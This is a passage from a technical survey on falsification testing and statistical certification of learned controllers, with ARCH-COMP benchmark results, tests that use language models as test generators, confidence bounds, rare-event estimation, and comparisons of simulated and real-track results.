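Tools use very different surrogates. ARIsTEO fits a linear formula that predicts the next output from recent inputs and outputs. FlexiFal uses a decision tree to predict robustness directly. FReaK transforms the signals so that a linear model can imitate nonlinear motion, then calculates the worst input for that model. In *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), FReaK found inputs that violated the magnet's basic requirement after an average of 2.0 simulations in the free format and 37.2 in the fixed one. It also found violations of the first-gear and fourth-gear requirements in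 every free-format trial, after averages of 8.7 and 2.4 simulations. Its model of the traces probably helped with the gear requirements, because engine speed changes smoothly even when the gear doesn't.

Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, train a small neural network to predict the magnet's acceleration, turn the network into a short formula, and give that formula to a solver. The solver needs a smooth objective, so they replace each maximum in the robustness calculation with

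$$\max(a_1, \dots, a_m) \approx \frac{1}{k}\log\sum_i e^{k a_i}$$

With the paper's setting of $k = 2$, the approximate maximum of 0.02 and 0.05 is 0.38 instead of 0.05. The final check uses exact robustness, which matters because this error is several times the magnet's tolerance.

The method of Kötz and colleagues found a violation of the basic requirement after 3.0 simulations on average, and of the version with a tolerance factor of 0.04 after 2.4. But the comparison with the ARCH-COMP tools isn't fair, because the solver could change the reference to any value in its range every 0.2 seconds, while the competition requires at least 3 seconds between jumps. Their counterexamples change the reference so often that the magnet has no time to settle, which would defeat almost any controller.

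A surrogate method fails when its model can't approximate the system. Kötz and colleagues leave systems that switch between modes, such as a gearbox, to future work. Fitting the surrogate also takes time, so the method is worth using mainly when the real simulation is slow.

### Reinforcement learning and adaptive stress testing

The methods described so far usually choose the whole input before the run starts, but reinforcement learning can choose it step by step during the run. A second learned agent observes the plant, picks the next stretch of input, and earns a reward for bringing the system closer to failure. Over many runs, it learns to cause failures.

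A reward given only at the end of a run doesn't show which of the agent's choices helped. CRLFal, a new tool in ARCH-COMP 2026, therefore calculates a reward after each step, based on how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation. With a limit of 100 simulations, it found a violation of the transmission's speed requirement, AT1, in all ten fixed-format trials, after 30.7 simulations on average. Random testing found no violation in ten trials of 1,500 simulations each.

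Minimising robustness often leads to extreme inputs, which may be very unlikely in use. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. It needs a model of the operating distribution, which describes how often each input or situation occurs in real use. If $p(a_t)$ is the probability of disturbance $a_t$ at step $t$, the aim is

$$\max \sum_t \log p(a_t) \quad \text{such that the trace violates the requirement}$$

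Suppose a drone crashes in two tests, one with a single gust of four standard deviations in otherwise calm air, and the other with four gusts of 1.5 standard deviations. If gusts are independent and normally distributed, the log-likelihood of the four smaller gusts is higher by 3.5. That makes them about 33 times as likely, so an engineer would want to fix that failure first.

The agent receives the log-probability of each disturbance as a reward, and a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. The penalty is usually smaller for a near miss, so the method needs a useful measure of how close a run came to failure, and it works poorly when that measure barely changes between runs. The results also depend on the probabilities assigned to disturbances. For example, if the tester underestimates how often strong gusts occur, the search will be biased against failures caused by them. The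 search can also keep returning small variations of one likely failure while missing others.

### Automata learning

FalCAuN reduces the system to a finite state machine, a list of states with rules for moving between them. For the transmission, it allows three throttle values (0, 50 and 100) and two brake values (0 and 325), and changes them every two seconds. These choices still allow about 470 billion input sequences over 30 seconds. The state machine makes the problem manageable by treating histories as the same state if the system behaves the same way after them.

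Once FalCAuN has learned the machine, a program called a model checker looks for a path that breaks the requirement, and the simulator tests that path. FalCAuN can reuse the machine for several requirements, which saves simulations when there are many. In the free format, FalCAuN found inputs that broke AT1 in all ten trials, after 448 simulations on average.

FalCAuN's coarse steps are too long for a requirement with a time limit of 0.05 seconds. Using steps that short makes the number of sequences explode, as does adding more inputs or more values per input. Coarse steps can also lead to false failures, because FalCAuN ignores some of what happens between them.

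### Using a cheap simulator to guide an expensive one

A tester can often make a simulator faster by lengthening its time step or simplifying its physics. Multi-fidelity search uses such a coarse simulator to decide where to run the accurate one. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, link the two with

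$$\rho_{\text{fine}}(p) = \eta\,\rho_{\text{coarse}}(p) + \text{gap}(p)$$

The number $\eta$ describes how closely the coarse result follows the accurate one, and a Gaussian process models the remaining gap. At each step, the search picks the input and simulator expected to provide the most information per unit of computing time, where information means a reduction in uncertainty about where robustness is lowest. If an accurate run takes 5 units of time and would provide 1 unit of information, while a coarse run takes 1 and would provide 0.3, the search picks the coarse run because it would provide 0.3 units of information per unit of time, compared with 0.2 for the accurate run.

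Shahrooei and colleagues' method, which uses coarse simulators to steer the search, cut the number of runs of the accurate simulator by up to 20 percent on a cart balancing a pole. This is weak evidence for the method, partly because random search did almost as well, reaching an average lowest robustness of −0.098 compared with −0.102. The coarse simulators were also made by adding noise to the accurate one or rounding its numbers, so they all had the same physics. A real coarse simulator may leave out the effect that causes a failure, such as a sensor delay, and would then steer the search away from that failure. A tester can guard against this by reserving some runs of the accurate simulator for random inputs.

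### Results from ARCH-COMP 2026

Eight tools took part in the 2026 competition. The teams ran ten trials per requirement on their own computers, normally with up to 1,500 simulations per trial. Khandait and colleagues declared no overall winner, because no tool was best throughout and several covered only some of the benchmarks.

Five of the eight tools have results for the magnet's neural controller. Ψ-TaLiRo has results for two methods, ConBO-LS and Part-X. The table shows how many of the ten trials found a failure, followed by the average number of simulations in those successful trials. A dash means no result.

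| Method | Basic, free format | Basic, fixed format | Factor 0.04, free format | Factor 0.04, fixed format | NNx, fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 10 (38.6) | 10 (277.2) | – | – | 8 (457.1) |
| ARIsTEO (surrogate) | 3 (25.0) | 10 (129.2) | 0 | 4 (357.8) | 10 (141.5) |
| ATheNA (simulated annealing) | 10 (198.3) | 10 (52.9) | 0 | 1 (305.0) | 10 (227.6) |
| ForeSee (tree search and CMA-ES) | 10 (72.9) | 10 (126.6) | 9 (326.1) | 5 (808.8) | 0 |
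| GLLMPro (language model) | – | 10 (158.2) | – | 10 (170.1) | – |
| ConBO-LS (Bayesian) | 10 (366.9) | 10 (75.9) | 0 | 0 | 10 (143.7) |
| Part-X (Bayesian, by region) | 10 (15.2) | 10 (145.8) | – | – | 10 (190.7) |

A third requirement, NNx, is tested with the reference kept between 1.95 and 2.05. The magnet must first rise above 3.2 within a second, then come back and settle near 2. In the free format, none of the four methods tested on NNx found an input that violated it.

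The table corrects an error in two earlier sections, which attributed ARIsTEO's scores at factor 0.04 to random testing. Those scores were zero out of ten in the free format and four out of ten in the fixed format. According to the 2025 report, random testing was not assessed at this factor in the free format, so there is no evidence that it misses these failures.

For the basic requirement in the free format, only Part-X clearly beat random testing. ARIsTEO's average of 25.0 simulations is also better than random testing's, but it excludes seven failed trials. If those trials used their full budgets, ARIsTEO needed about 3,500 simulations for each failure it found. In the fixed format, where failures are rarer, every method beat random testing.

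Small differences in the table mean little, because an average over ten trials is typically off by about a third if every run has the same chance of finding a failure. On the same benchmark, ForeSee's average for the basic requirement in the free format was 122.8 in 2024, 115.1 in 2025 and 72.9 in 2026.

The budgets also differed. ConBO-LS had to share 1,500 simulations among all of a model's requirements, while Part-X could use 2,000 for each requirement. The competition's checking program didn't confirm the magnet results of ARIsTEO and ATheNA. The same thing happened in 2025, but a manual inspection that year found that the inputs did cause failures.

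### Language models as test generators

GLLMPro uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, to generate test inputs. The prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the robustness of earlier tests. In 2026, GLLMPro was the only method to find a violation of the factor-0.04 requirement in all ten fixed-format trials.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published a similar tool, LLM-Falsifier, in September 2026. It uses GPT-5 mini, which proposes one input at a time and receives the robustness, a few samples of the output signals, and the moment that determined the robustness. They compared LLM-Falsifier with the 2025 ARCH-COMP tools in the free format, but allowed it only 100 simulations per run to save money. It ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements. On six of them, it found a failure with its first input in all ten runs.

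It succeeded in one of ten runs on the magnet's basic requirement, after 97 simulations, while random testing succeeded every time and needed fewer than half as many on average. The low limit may explain part of this. GLLMPro needed a median of 113 simulations for the basic requirement in the fixed format, so a limit of 100 would have stopped at least half of those trials.

Signal names explain much of the difference between the car and the magnet. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, prompts with different amounts of information. When the prompt only numbered the inputs, the model needed 25.2 simulations on average to break AT1 and failed in one run of ten. When the prompt named the throttle, brake and speed and included the requirement, the model needed 1.4 simulations on average and succeeded in every run. Anyone who knows cars would try full throttle without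 braking, but the names "Ref" and "Pos" don't suggest which reference signal will keep a magnet from settling.

The experiment added the names and the requirement together, so it doesn't show how much the names contributed on their own. Adding both could also lower the success rate. On one chasing-cars requirement, the model succeeded in all ten runs with numbered inputs, but in only five when given the names and the requirement.

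LLM-Falsifier's first place on NNx looks doubtful. It found a failure with its first input in every run, while FReaK needed 192 simulations. The smaller model also succeeded on its first input every time, with a prompt that numbered the inputs and left out the requirement. A first guess based on so little information can't have depended much on reasoning. The most likely explanation is that the researchers set up the benchmark differently.

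These tests are still black-box by the definition in the first section, because the language model has no access to the controller's weights or code. However, LLM-Falsifier reads the signal names from the simulation's files and has general knowledge about cars that a numerical search lacks. It may also have specific knowledge of these benchmarks, because the ARCH-COMP reports are public and include ATheNA's hand-written hints, such as using high throttle and low brake for AT1. If the reports were in the model's training data, its results on these benchmarks would overstate how well it does on a new system. Testing it on an unpublished plant, or with the signal names swapped, would help to check for this.

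A counterexample from a language model is as valid as any other, because the simulator runs the input and the formula determines whether the output is a failure. The main drawback is speed. GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds per step on the transmission benchmark, so 100 steps would take more than two hours. If a simulation takes one second, random testing can do 1,500 runs in 25 minutes. A language model therefore makes most sense when each simulation takes minutes or hours.

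### Larger learned controllers

Recent studies have tested controllers that are larger than the magnet's, are trained by reinforcement learning and often take richer inputs. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues test a simulated car that steers along a winding track using sensor images. The search places three obstacles on the track to make the car hit something. A longer track makes the problem harder because there are more places to search. The table shows averages over 20 attempts.

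| Search method | Tests until failure, short track | Medium track | Long track | Simulated control steps, long track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84 | 182 | 240 | 21,726 |
| Genetic (evolutionary) | 96 | 193 | 211 | 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 | 123 | 156 | 14,411 |
| Tree search | 57 | 96 | 110 | 7,518 |

On the long track, random testing found about 4 failures per 1,000 tests and the tree search found about 9. The tree search starts from a layout it has already simulated, usually one that came close to a collision, and moves some of the obstacles. It then simulates only the part of the run after the car could first detect the change, so its advantage over random testing is even larger in control steps than in tests. Bayesian optimisation also did well, but Elimelech and colleagues had to fix the number of obstacles and describe their positions differently before it worked.

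The genetic algorithm did worse than random testing on the two shorter tracks. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in several more recent methods. It compared random testing with five fuzzers, which are programs that generate many varied inputs, often by altering earlier ones. The controllers had between 134,000 and 1.5 million weights.

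| Task | Weights | Numbers that define an input | Failures per 1,000 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 134,000 | 2 | 11 |
| Walking on two legs over rough ground | 690,000 | 15 | 16 |
| Driving in city traffic | 1.5 million | 66 | 72 |

Random testing did better than many of the fuzzers on the simple tasks, but guidance became more important in more complex environments. MDPFuzz found the most failures overall, though these tended to be similar, while SeqDivFuzz found a wider variety. The choice between them depends on whether the tester wants to find a failure quickly or learn how many different ways the controller can fail.

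Good training makes the search harder, because many of these methods look for runs in which the controller earns a low reward. Lin and colleagues point out that a well-trained controller earns a high reward almost everywhere. In the pole-balancing task, every successful run earns exactly the same reward, so, as in the gearbox example, comparing successful runs doesn't guide the search toward a failure.

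A search can also find situations that no controller could handle. Kang and colleagues therefore count a failure only if a second, independently trained controller succeeds with the same input. This excludes impossible tasks, but also real failures that both controllers share. The two groups disagree about what is impossible. In the hill task, Kang and colleagues exclude as invalid starts at the bottom of the valley with no speed, while Lin and colleagues recommend starting in the middle with no speed as the hardest fair test.

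## What a suite that finds no failure shows

A search that finds no counterexample produces a list of passed tests. The list's value depends on how much of the permitted input space the tests cover and how the tester chose the inputs.

### Ten billion tests, and ways to run fewer

In the transmission example of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, trying ten values at each of the ten control points would take 10 billion tests, or about 317 years at one second each. This grid would still leave gaps of 11 units between neighbouring throttle values. Testers therefore use partial measures of coverage.

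Space-filling sampling spreads a limited number of tests as evenly as possible. A tester can judge the result by the size of the largest region without a test. When each input consists of two numbers, 1,000 tests leave only small gaps. With ten numbers, cutting every range in half makes 1,024 boxes, so 1,000 tests leave at least 24 boxes empty.

Combinatorial testing covers every combination of values for each small group of factors. Ten factors with ten values each have 4,500 pairs of values. One test contains 45 of them, so a suite needs at least 100 tests to include every pair, and a few hundred are enough in practice. But such a suite can miss failures that depend on more than two factors. For example, the transmission breaks its speed requirement, AT1, only with nearly full throttle for 20 seconds and almost no braking, which involves about six of the ten factors.

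Scenario categories group inputs by situation, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out, and the tester runs some tests in each. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that the boundaries between categories are partly arbitrary, and that even covering every category gives no estimate of how often the system will crash. Counting the faults found doesn't give one either. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60 percent of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, so fixing ten such faults would barely improve a system's reliability.

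Testing by category can be much better or much worse than drawing situations as they occur in use. Suppose all failures fall in one of 20 categories, and a tester has 1,000 tests. The tester can draw all of them from real use or run 50 in each category. The formulas of Zhao and colleagues give these chances of missing the fault:

| Failing category's share of use | Share of that category that fails | Missed by 1,000 tests drawn from use | Missed by 50 tests per category |
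|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.7% | 61% |

Categories help with rare, dangerous situations, provided that somebody thought of them. They waste tests when the fault lies in ordinary use.

### Clearing a region around each pass

A pass can say something about untested inputs if robustness changes only gradually. Suppose that moving the input by one unit changes the robustness by at most $L$, which mathematicians call the Lipschitz constant:

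$$|\rho(p) - \rho(q)| \le L\,\|p - q\|$$

Suppose input $p$ passes with margin $r$, and robustness changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs. Robustness must drop by at least $r$ for another input to fail, so every input closer to $p$ than $r/L$ also passes. These inputs form a ball around $p$. If the balls around all the tests in a passing suite cover the input space, the suite proves that the simulated controller never fails.

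The trouble is the number of balls. Take the magnet with three constant reference values, each between 1 and 3, and suppose that $L$ is 0.4 and every test passes with a margin of 0.04. The radius is then 0.1. If distance means the largest change in any one number, each ball is a cube with sides of 0.2, and ten cubes fit along each range. Covering the space takes $10^3$, or 1,000, tests. With ten numbers instead of three, it takes 10 billion again. In general, for $d$ numbers with ranges of width $w$, the count is

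$$\left(\frac{wL}{2r}\right)^d$$

Halving the margin doubles the number of cubes along each range, which multiplies the total by 8 for three numbers and by 1,024 for ten. With straight-line distance and the same $L$, the cleared region is a ball inside the cube. In ten dimensions that ball fills 0.25 percent of the cube, so the suite would need at least 400 times as many tests.

Testers also rarely know $L$. Calculating it requires the equations of the plant and the controller, and a black-box tester lacks at least the controller's. Even a known worst-case value can be too large to be useful. Kim's bound on the distance between two simulated states, described earlier, grew by a factor of about $10^{13}$ in one second, and with an $L$ of that size, a passing test rules out failure for almost no other inputs. No finite $L$ exists where robustness jumps, as it does when a gearbox changes gear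 or the magnet just misses a deadline. A tester can estimate $L$ from the steepest change between tests already run, but the estimate will be too low if robustness changes more steeply in an untested region.

### How many passes support a failure rate

Statistics supports a weaker claim that doesn't need $L$. It concerns how often the controller fails, and leaves open whether it ever does.

If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ runs all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the more surprising a clean result becomes. Setting the chance of a clean result to 5 percent and solving for $p$ gives the 95 percent upper limit:

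$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 299 passes and no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 percent. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about 3 million passes. The 95 percent means that if the true failure rate were 1 percent or higher, at least 95 out of 100 suites of 299 tests would, on average, contain a failure.

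A suite with failures can still support a limit on the failure rate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for $k$ failures. With one failure allowed, a 1 percent limit takes 473 runs instead of the 299 needed with none. If engineers change the controller after a failure, the count starts again because the earlier runs tested a different controller.

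The limit applies to one run, so it can look low even when the risk over longer use is high. A run of the magnet benchmark lasts 40 seconds, so an hour of use is like 90 runs. At a failure rate of 1 percent per run, the chance of at least one failure in that hour is about 60 percent.

The formula also requires the tester to draw inputs from the operating distribution. In the fixed format, random testing found no violation of AT1 in ten trials of 1,500 runs each. These 15,000 passes support an upper limit of 0.02 percent on the failure rate, but only for inputs drawn the same way, with every pedal position equally likely. An ordinary driver can violate AT1 by holding the throttle down without braking, which random testing almost never does, so the limit could be far too low for real driving. A saboteur who planted a trigger during training could exploit the same weakness by choosing one that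 ordinary inputs never contain.

### Why passes from a directed search do not count

If a search tries to cause a failure and all 1,500 runs pass, that may well be stronger evidence than 1,500 random passes, but the formula above doesn't apply to it. The search picks each input in light of earlier results, so the runs aren't independent. Simulated annealing can make hundreds of runs with small changes around one low point, nearly repeating the same test. How often the search tries a kind of input also has no fixed relation to how often that kind occurs in use.

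A tester can use part of the budget to search for failures and the rest for separate random runs that support an upper limit on the probability of failure. Engineers fix whatever the search finds before the random runs begin, because any later change to the controller would invalidate those runs.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Random runs are inefficient when failures are rare. Estimating a failure rate $p$ to within a relative error of $\epsilon$ takes roughly $1/(p\,\epsilon^2)$ runs. A rate of one in a million and an error of 10 percent would require about 100 million runs.

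Importance sampling draws dangerous inputs more often than they occur in use and corrects for this by weighting each run. The weight is the input's probability in use divided by its probability in the test. Suppose a drone meets a strong gust on one flight in 1,000, and the tester puts one in half of the simulated flights. A flight with a strong gust then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and a flight without one has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or almost 2. If 50 of 1,000 simulated flights crash, all in strong gusts, the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000. Ordinary random testing would take 10,000 flights on average to produce one such crash.

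The zero-failure formula no longer applies, because a failure now counts as its weight instead of as 1. Dietrich and colleagues derive a replacement that holds for any number of runs $N$:

$$p \le \bar{Z} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W_{\max}$$

$\bar{Z}$ is the weighted estimate, $\hat{V}$ is the variance of the weighted results, $\beta$ is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence, and $W_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight. $W_{\max}$ stays small because a fixed share of the inputs is always drawn from the operating distribution. If that share is half, no weight exceeds 2.

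For the drone, the three terms are about 0.0001, 0.00004 and 0.017, so the guaranteed limit is 1.7 percent, although the estimate is 0.01 percent. The last term is by far the largest because a crash in calm air would have a weight of almost 2, and the 500 calm flights can't rule out occasional crashes there. A thousand ordinary random flights without a crash would have given a limit of 0.3 percent. So importance sampling is a poor way to certify a controller that hasn't failed, at least with this bound. It is worthwhile when the tester knows where the failures are and wants an accurate rate.

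Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on a case of that kind, in which a simulated car had to brake behind another one. They calculated the supposedly safe starting states assuming the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, but limited it to 3 in the simulation, so some of those states led to a crash. With importance sampling, the gap between the upper limit and the true failure rate shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of runs, compared with about $1/\sqrt{N}$ for ordinary sampling. Ten times as many runs therefore cut the gap to about a tenth with importance sampling and about a third with ordinary sampling.

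Splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure by breaking it into a series of more common events. For a car, these could be coming within 10 metres of an obstacle, then 5, then 2, then 1, then hitting it. The tester starts with random runs, keeps those that came closest, and replaces the rest with slightly altered copies of them, using a rule that preserves the relative probabilities of the inputs. The tester then measures what share of the new batch reaches the next level, and repeats. If one run in ten gets from each level to the next, five levels give a crash rate of $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000, and the tester never has to estimate a probability smaller than one in ten.

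In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) used splitting to test OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system for motorways that recognises its surroundings with neural networks. They estimated one failure per 1,250 simulated miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods need. This advantage should grow as the failure probability $p$ falls, because for a given number of runs the relative variance of the estimate grows with $\log(1/p)$ under splitting and with $1/p$ under ordinary sampling. The estimate still depends on their model of how other drivers behave, which supplies the operating distribution.

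Both methods can miss a kind of failure altogether. Importance sampling can fail if the tester's chosen distribution doesn't cover the failing inputs well, as *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) points out. Splitting can follow one route to a crash and discard early the runs that would have reached a crash by another. The estimate is then too low, and the tester can't tell this from the data.

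### A clean record that was wrong

A test result with no violations can be misleading, as the steam condenser from the first section shows. Its input stays between 3.99 and 4.01, and its pressure must end up between 87 and 87.5. Khandait and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, no tool with a result for this benchmark found a violation in either input format.

Khandait and colleagues reported that in 2025 FReaK broke the same requirement in all ten free-format trials, after 45.1 simulations on average. No other tool with a result broke it that year. The organisers kept the benchmark unchanged for 2026, but FReaK didn't enter, so no tool found a failure.

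The failures were known before then. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) introduced the case and compared four search methods, with 50 attempts each.

| Method | Attempts that found a failure | Average simulations | Average lowest robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 600 | 0.084 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 | 0.050 |
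| Random sampling with gradient search | 50 of 50 | 87 | −0.0018 |
| Simulated annealing with gradient search | 50 of 50 | 62 | −0.0016 |

The gradient search computes which change to the whole input signal would lower the robustness fastest. It uses linear approximations of the closed loop, which Simulink can provide, so the method is grey-box. FReaK did not need that access because it fitted its own model to the traces.

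A tester who had only the random runs would have found no warning in any of the arguments above. The margins looked comfortable, since a pressure in the exact middle of the range has a robustness of 0.25 and the worst random run still had about a third of that on average. The statistical limit would have been correct but weak, because 600 passes cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.5 percent.

The continuity argument would have given a false proof if a tester had estimated $L$ from constant inputs. Yaghoubi and Fainekos report a robustness of 0.241 for a constant input of 3.99, 0.206 for 4.00 and 0.171 for 4.01, an almost exactly linear fall of 3.5 per unit of input. A tester who took 3.5 as $L$ would calculate that the pass at 4.00 rules out failure for every input within 0.206/3.5 = 0.059, which is almost six times as far as the input is allowed to move. But some signals that vary over time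 within the permitted range do fail, so the true $L$ must be at least 0.208/0.01, or about 21.

On average the pressure left the 0.5-wide range by less than 0.002, and an error in the simulator could easily be larger than that. Whether such small violations matter depends on why the limit is 87.5, but a tester who reports that the controller never leaves the range is wrong even if the violations are harmless.

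### Confidence bounds that print as zero

Part-X, which fits a separate model to each region of the input box, is the only entry in the competition that reports a result about inputs it didn't test. It concentrates its runs where the sign of the robustness is still unclear, and uses the fitted models to estimate the share of the box's volume that leads to failure, with lower and upper limits at 95 percent confidence.

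Random testing gives a rough check, because the share of uniformly random inputs that fail estimates the same volume. The last column comes from the random-testing results that Khandait and colleagues published for the fixed input format. These figures depend on the assumptions that unsuccessful trials used all 1,500 runs and that both methods used the same control points.

| Requirement | Part-X trials that found a failure | Part-X limits on the failing share | Failing share in random testing |
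|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet, basic | 10 of 10 | 0 to 14% | 0.4% |
| Fourth gear (AT54) | 10 of 10 | 0 to 7.7% | 2% |
| Second gear (AT52) | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 1.3% |
| Chasing cars, CC1 | 10 of 10 | 28 to 89% | 6% |
| Chasing cars, CCx | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 0.07% |

CCx requires each of the five cars to keep a distance of more than 7.5 from the next for 50 seconds. Part-X found a violating input in every fixed-format trial and nine of ten free-format trials, yet both of its limits on the volume of failing inputs are printed as zero in both formats. If robustness is continuous near a failing input, as Part-X assumes, the inputs right around it fail too, so the true volume can't be zero. Rounding doesn't explain the zeros, since the same table contains limits as small as 0.000027.

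Khandait and colleagues don't explain these results, and say they refrain from analysing them in depth. The likely cause is that the limits come from the fitted models, not from a count of failures. A CCx input in the fixed format has 40 numbers, and Part-X had at most 2,000 runs to explore them. A model fitted to so few points can predict a pass almost everywhere and miss a small failing region, even one that contains a known counterexample. The CC1 row suggests that the models can also overestimate the failing region.

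Part-X found no failure for the steam condenser, and its upper limit in the free format is again zero. This doesn't strictly contradict FReaK's ten successes, because FReaK may have used different control points. But someone who read that limit as a 95 percent guarantee would have concluded that practically no permitted input could cause a failure. Before relying on a model-based limit, a tester should at least compare it with the number of failures in random runs.

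### Failure rates too low to test

Civil aviation commonly requires that a catastrophic failure occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The zero-failure formula puts the testing needed to support this at 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in the early 1990s that nobody can measure software reliability at this level. They also concluded that combining several programs that each fail rarely doesn't solve the problem. The combined failure rate is low enough only if the programs fail independently, and showing that they do would take just as much testing. This objection applies strongly to neural controllers trained on the same data, which may well fail on the same inputs.

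Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. Suppose a tester knows only that a system has run for $t$ hours without failing, and considered all failure rates equally likely before the test. The chance that the system will survive another $t$ hours is then one half. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the system would therefore need to have already run for a billion hours without failing.

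Computing power has weakened the part of the argument about time. Ten thousand simulators running ten times faster than real time would get through 3 billion hours in 3.4 years. But the simulation would have to include every hazard that occurs at least once in a billion hours, because an hour simulated without a hazard provides no evidence about it. Rare-event methods reduce the number of runs, but they also need the simulation to include these hazards. Published tests of these methods also tend to stop at much higher rates. The examples in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) go down to one in 100,000.

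One reply is that testers usually do know something else. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues recommend for high-reliability claims, starts from a partial belief and assumes the worst about everything it leaves open. Suppose earlier evidence justifies a confidence $c$ that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and the tester wants to show that it is at most some larger value $p$. The most pessimistic assumption is that the rate is exactly $\varepsilon$ with probability $c$ and otherwise just above $p$. After $n$ passes, the confidence in the claim is

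$$\frac{c\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{c\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-c)\,(1-p)^n}$$

If testers are already 90 percent confident that the failure rate is at most one in 10 million, about 830,000 passes give 95 percent confidence that it is at most one in a million. Without the prior, this takes 3 million passes. With only 50 percent prior confidence it takes 3.3 million, so the prior no longer saves any testing. The saving depends on being fairly sure beforehand of a lower failure rate than the one being claimed. For hand-written software, such confidence can come from design reviews and the record of similar products. Zhao and colleagues consider how to get it for self-driving cars an open problem, and reviewers have even less to examine in a large neural network.

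Scenario-based estimates divide use into categories. If category $i$ accounts for a share $w_i$ of use and fails at rate $\theta_i$, the overall failure rate is $\sum_i w_i\theta_i$. Suppose a pedestrian steps out on one trip in 10,000. Then 299 passes in that category limit its contribution to one failure in a million trips. Rare categories therefore need far fewer tests, but ordinary driving makes up nearly all trips, so limiting its contribution to one in a million still takes about 3 million passes. The result also depends on the weights. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as the tester assumed, the limit on their contribution is ten times as high.

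Data from real trips need no weighting, because the trips follow the operating distribution by definition. A fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day would need 30 days without a failure to support a failure rate of one in a million trips, and 82 years to support one in a billion. Norden and colleagues cite an estimate that self-driving cars would have to cover hundreds of millions and possibly hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their safety. The public also bears the risk while the data are collected.

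Software updates are a further difficulty because the formula assumes one controller with a constant failure rate. A company that retrains its network every month never has more than a month of evidence for any one version. Reliability growth models use the whole history by extrapolating the trend in failures as engineers fix faults. Zhao and colleagues warn that nobody can trust these models in advance, and that they are least dependable for highly reliable software.

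## How far simulated results hold in reality

All the evidence in the previous section comes from simulated runs. The simulation gap is the difference between what the simulated and the real system do in the same test, and it can make a verdict wrong in two ways. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) use "false confidence" for cases where a simulator doesn't expose a failure that the real system has, and "false alarm" for cases where it reports a failure that doesn't happen in reality. Finding out how often each occurs requires running the same tests in simulation and on the real system.

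### A pedestrian who hesitates

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested a real car running Apollo, an open-source driving system that detects obstacles with neural networks. The car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, stops partway and then walks on. Three numbers define a test: how long the pedestrian waits before starting, how far they walk before stopping, and how long they stop. The car's centre must stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian, so the robustness is the smallest distance between them, in metres, minus 2.5.

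Researchers simulated 1,294 tests on a digital copy of a Californian test track, and about 2 percent failed. They picked seven tests to repeat on the real track: two that had failed, three that had passed but whose inputs were close to failing ones, and two whose inputs were surrounded by other passing ones. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set everything up, and about 25 runs took another half day.

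| Test | Simulated robustness (m) | Track runs | Unsafe track runs | Robustness on the track (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | −0.27 | 4 | 2 | −0.44 to 3.69 |
| F2 | −0.59 | 4 | 3 | −0.92 to 0.74 |
| M1 | 1.55 | 2 | 0 | 4.70 to 5.39 |
| M2 | 2.28 | 5 | 0 | 0.90 to 11.88 |
| M3 | 3.35 | 3 | 1 | −0.56 to 3.86 |
| S1 | 2.95 | 3 | 0 | 0.29 to 6.00 |
| S2 | 3.45 | 2 | 0 | 3.86 to 6.50 |

Eight track runs repeated tests that had failed in simulation. Five of them (62.5 percent) were unsafe, and in one of those five the car hit the dummy. Another 15 runs repeated tests that had passed in simulation, and 14 of them (93.3 percent) were safe.

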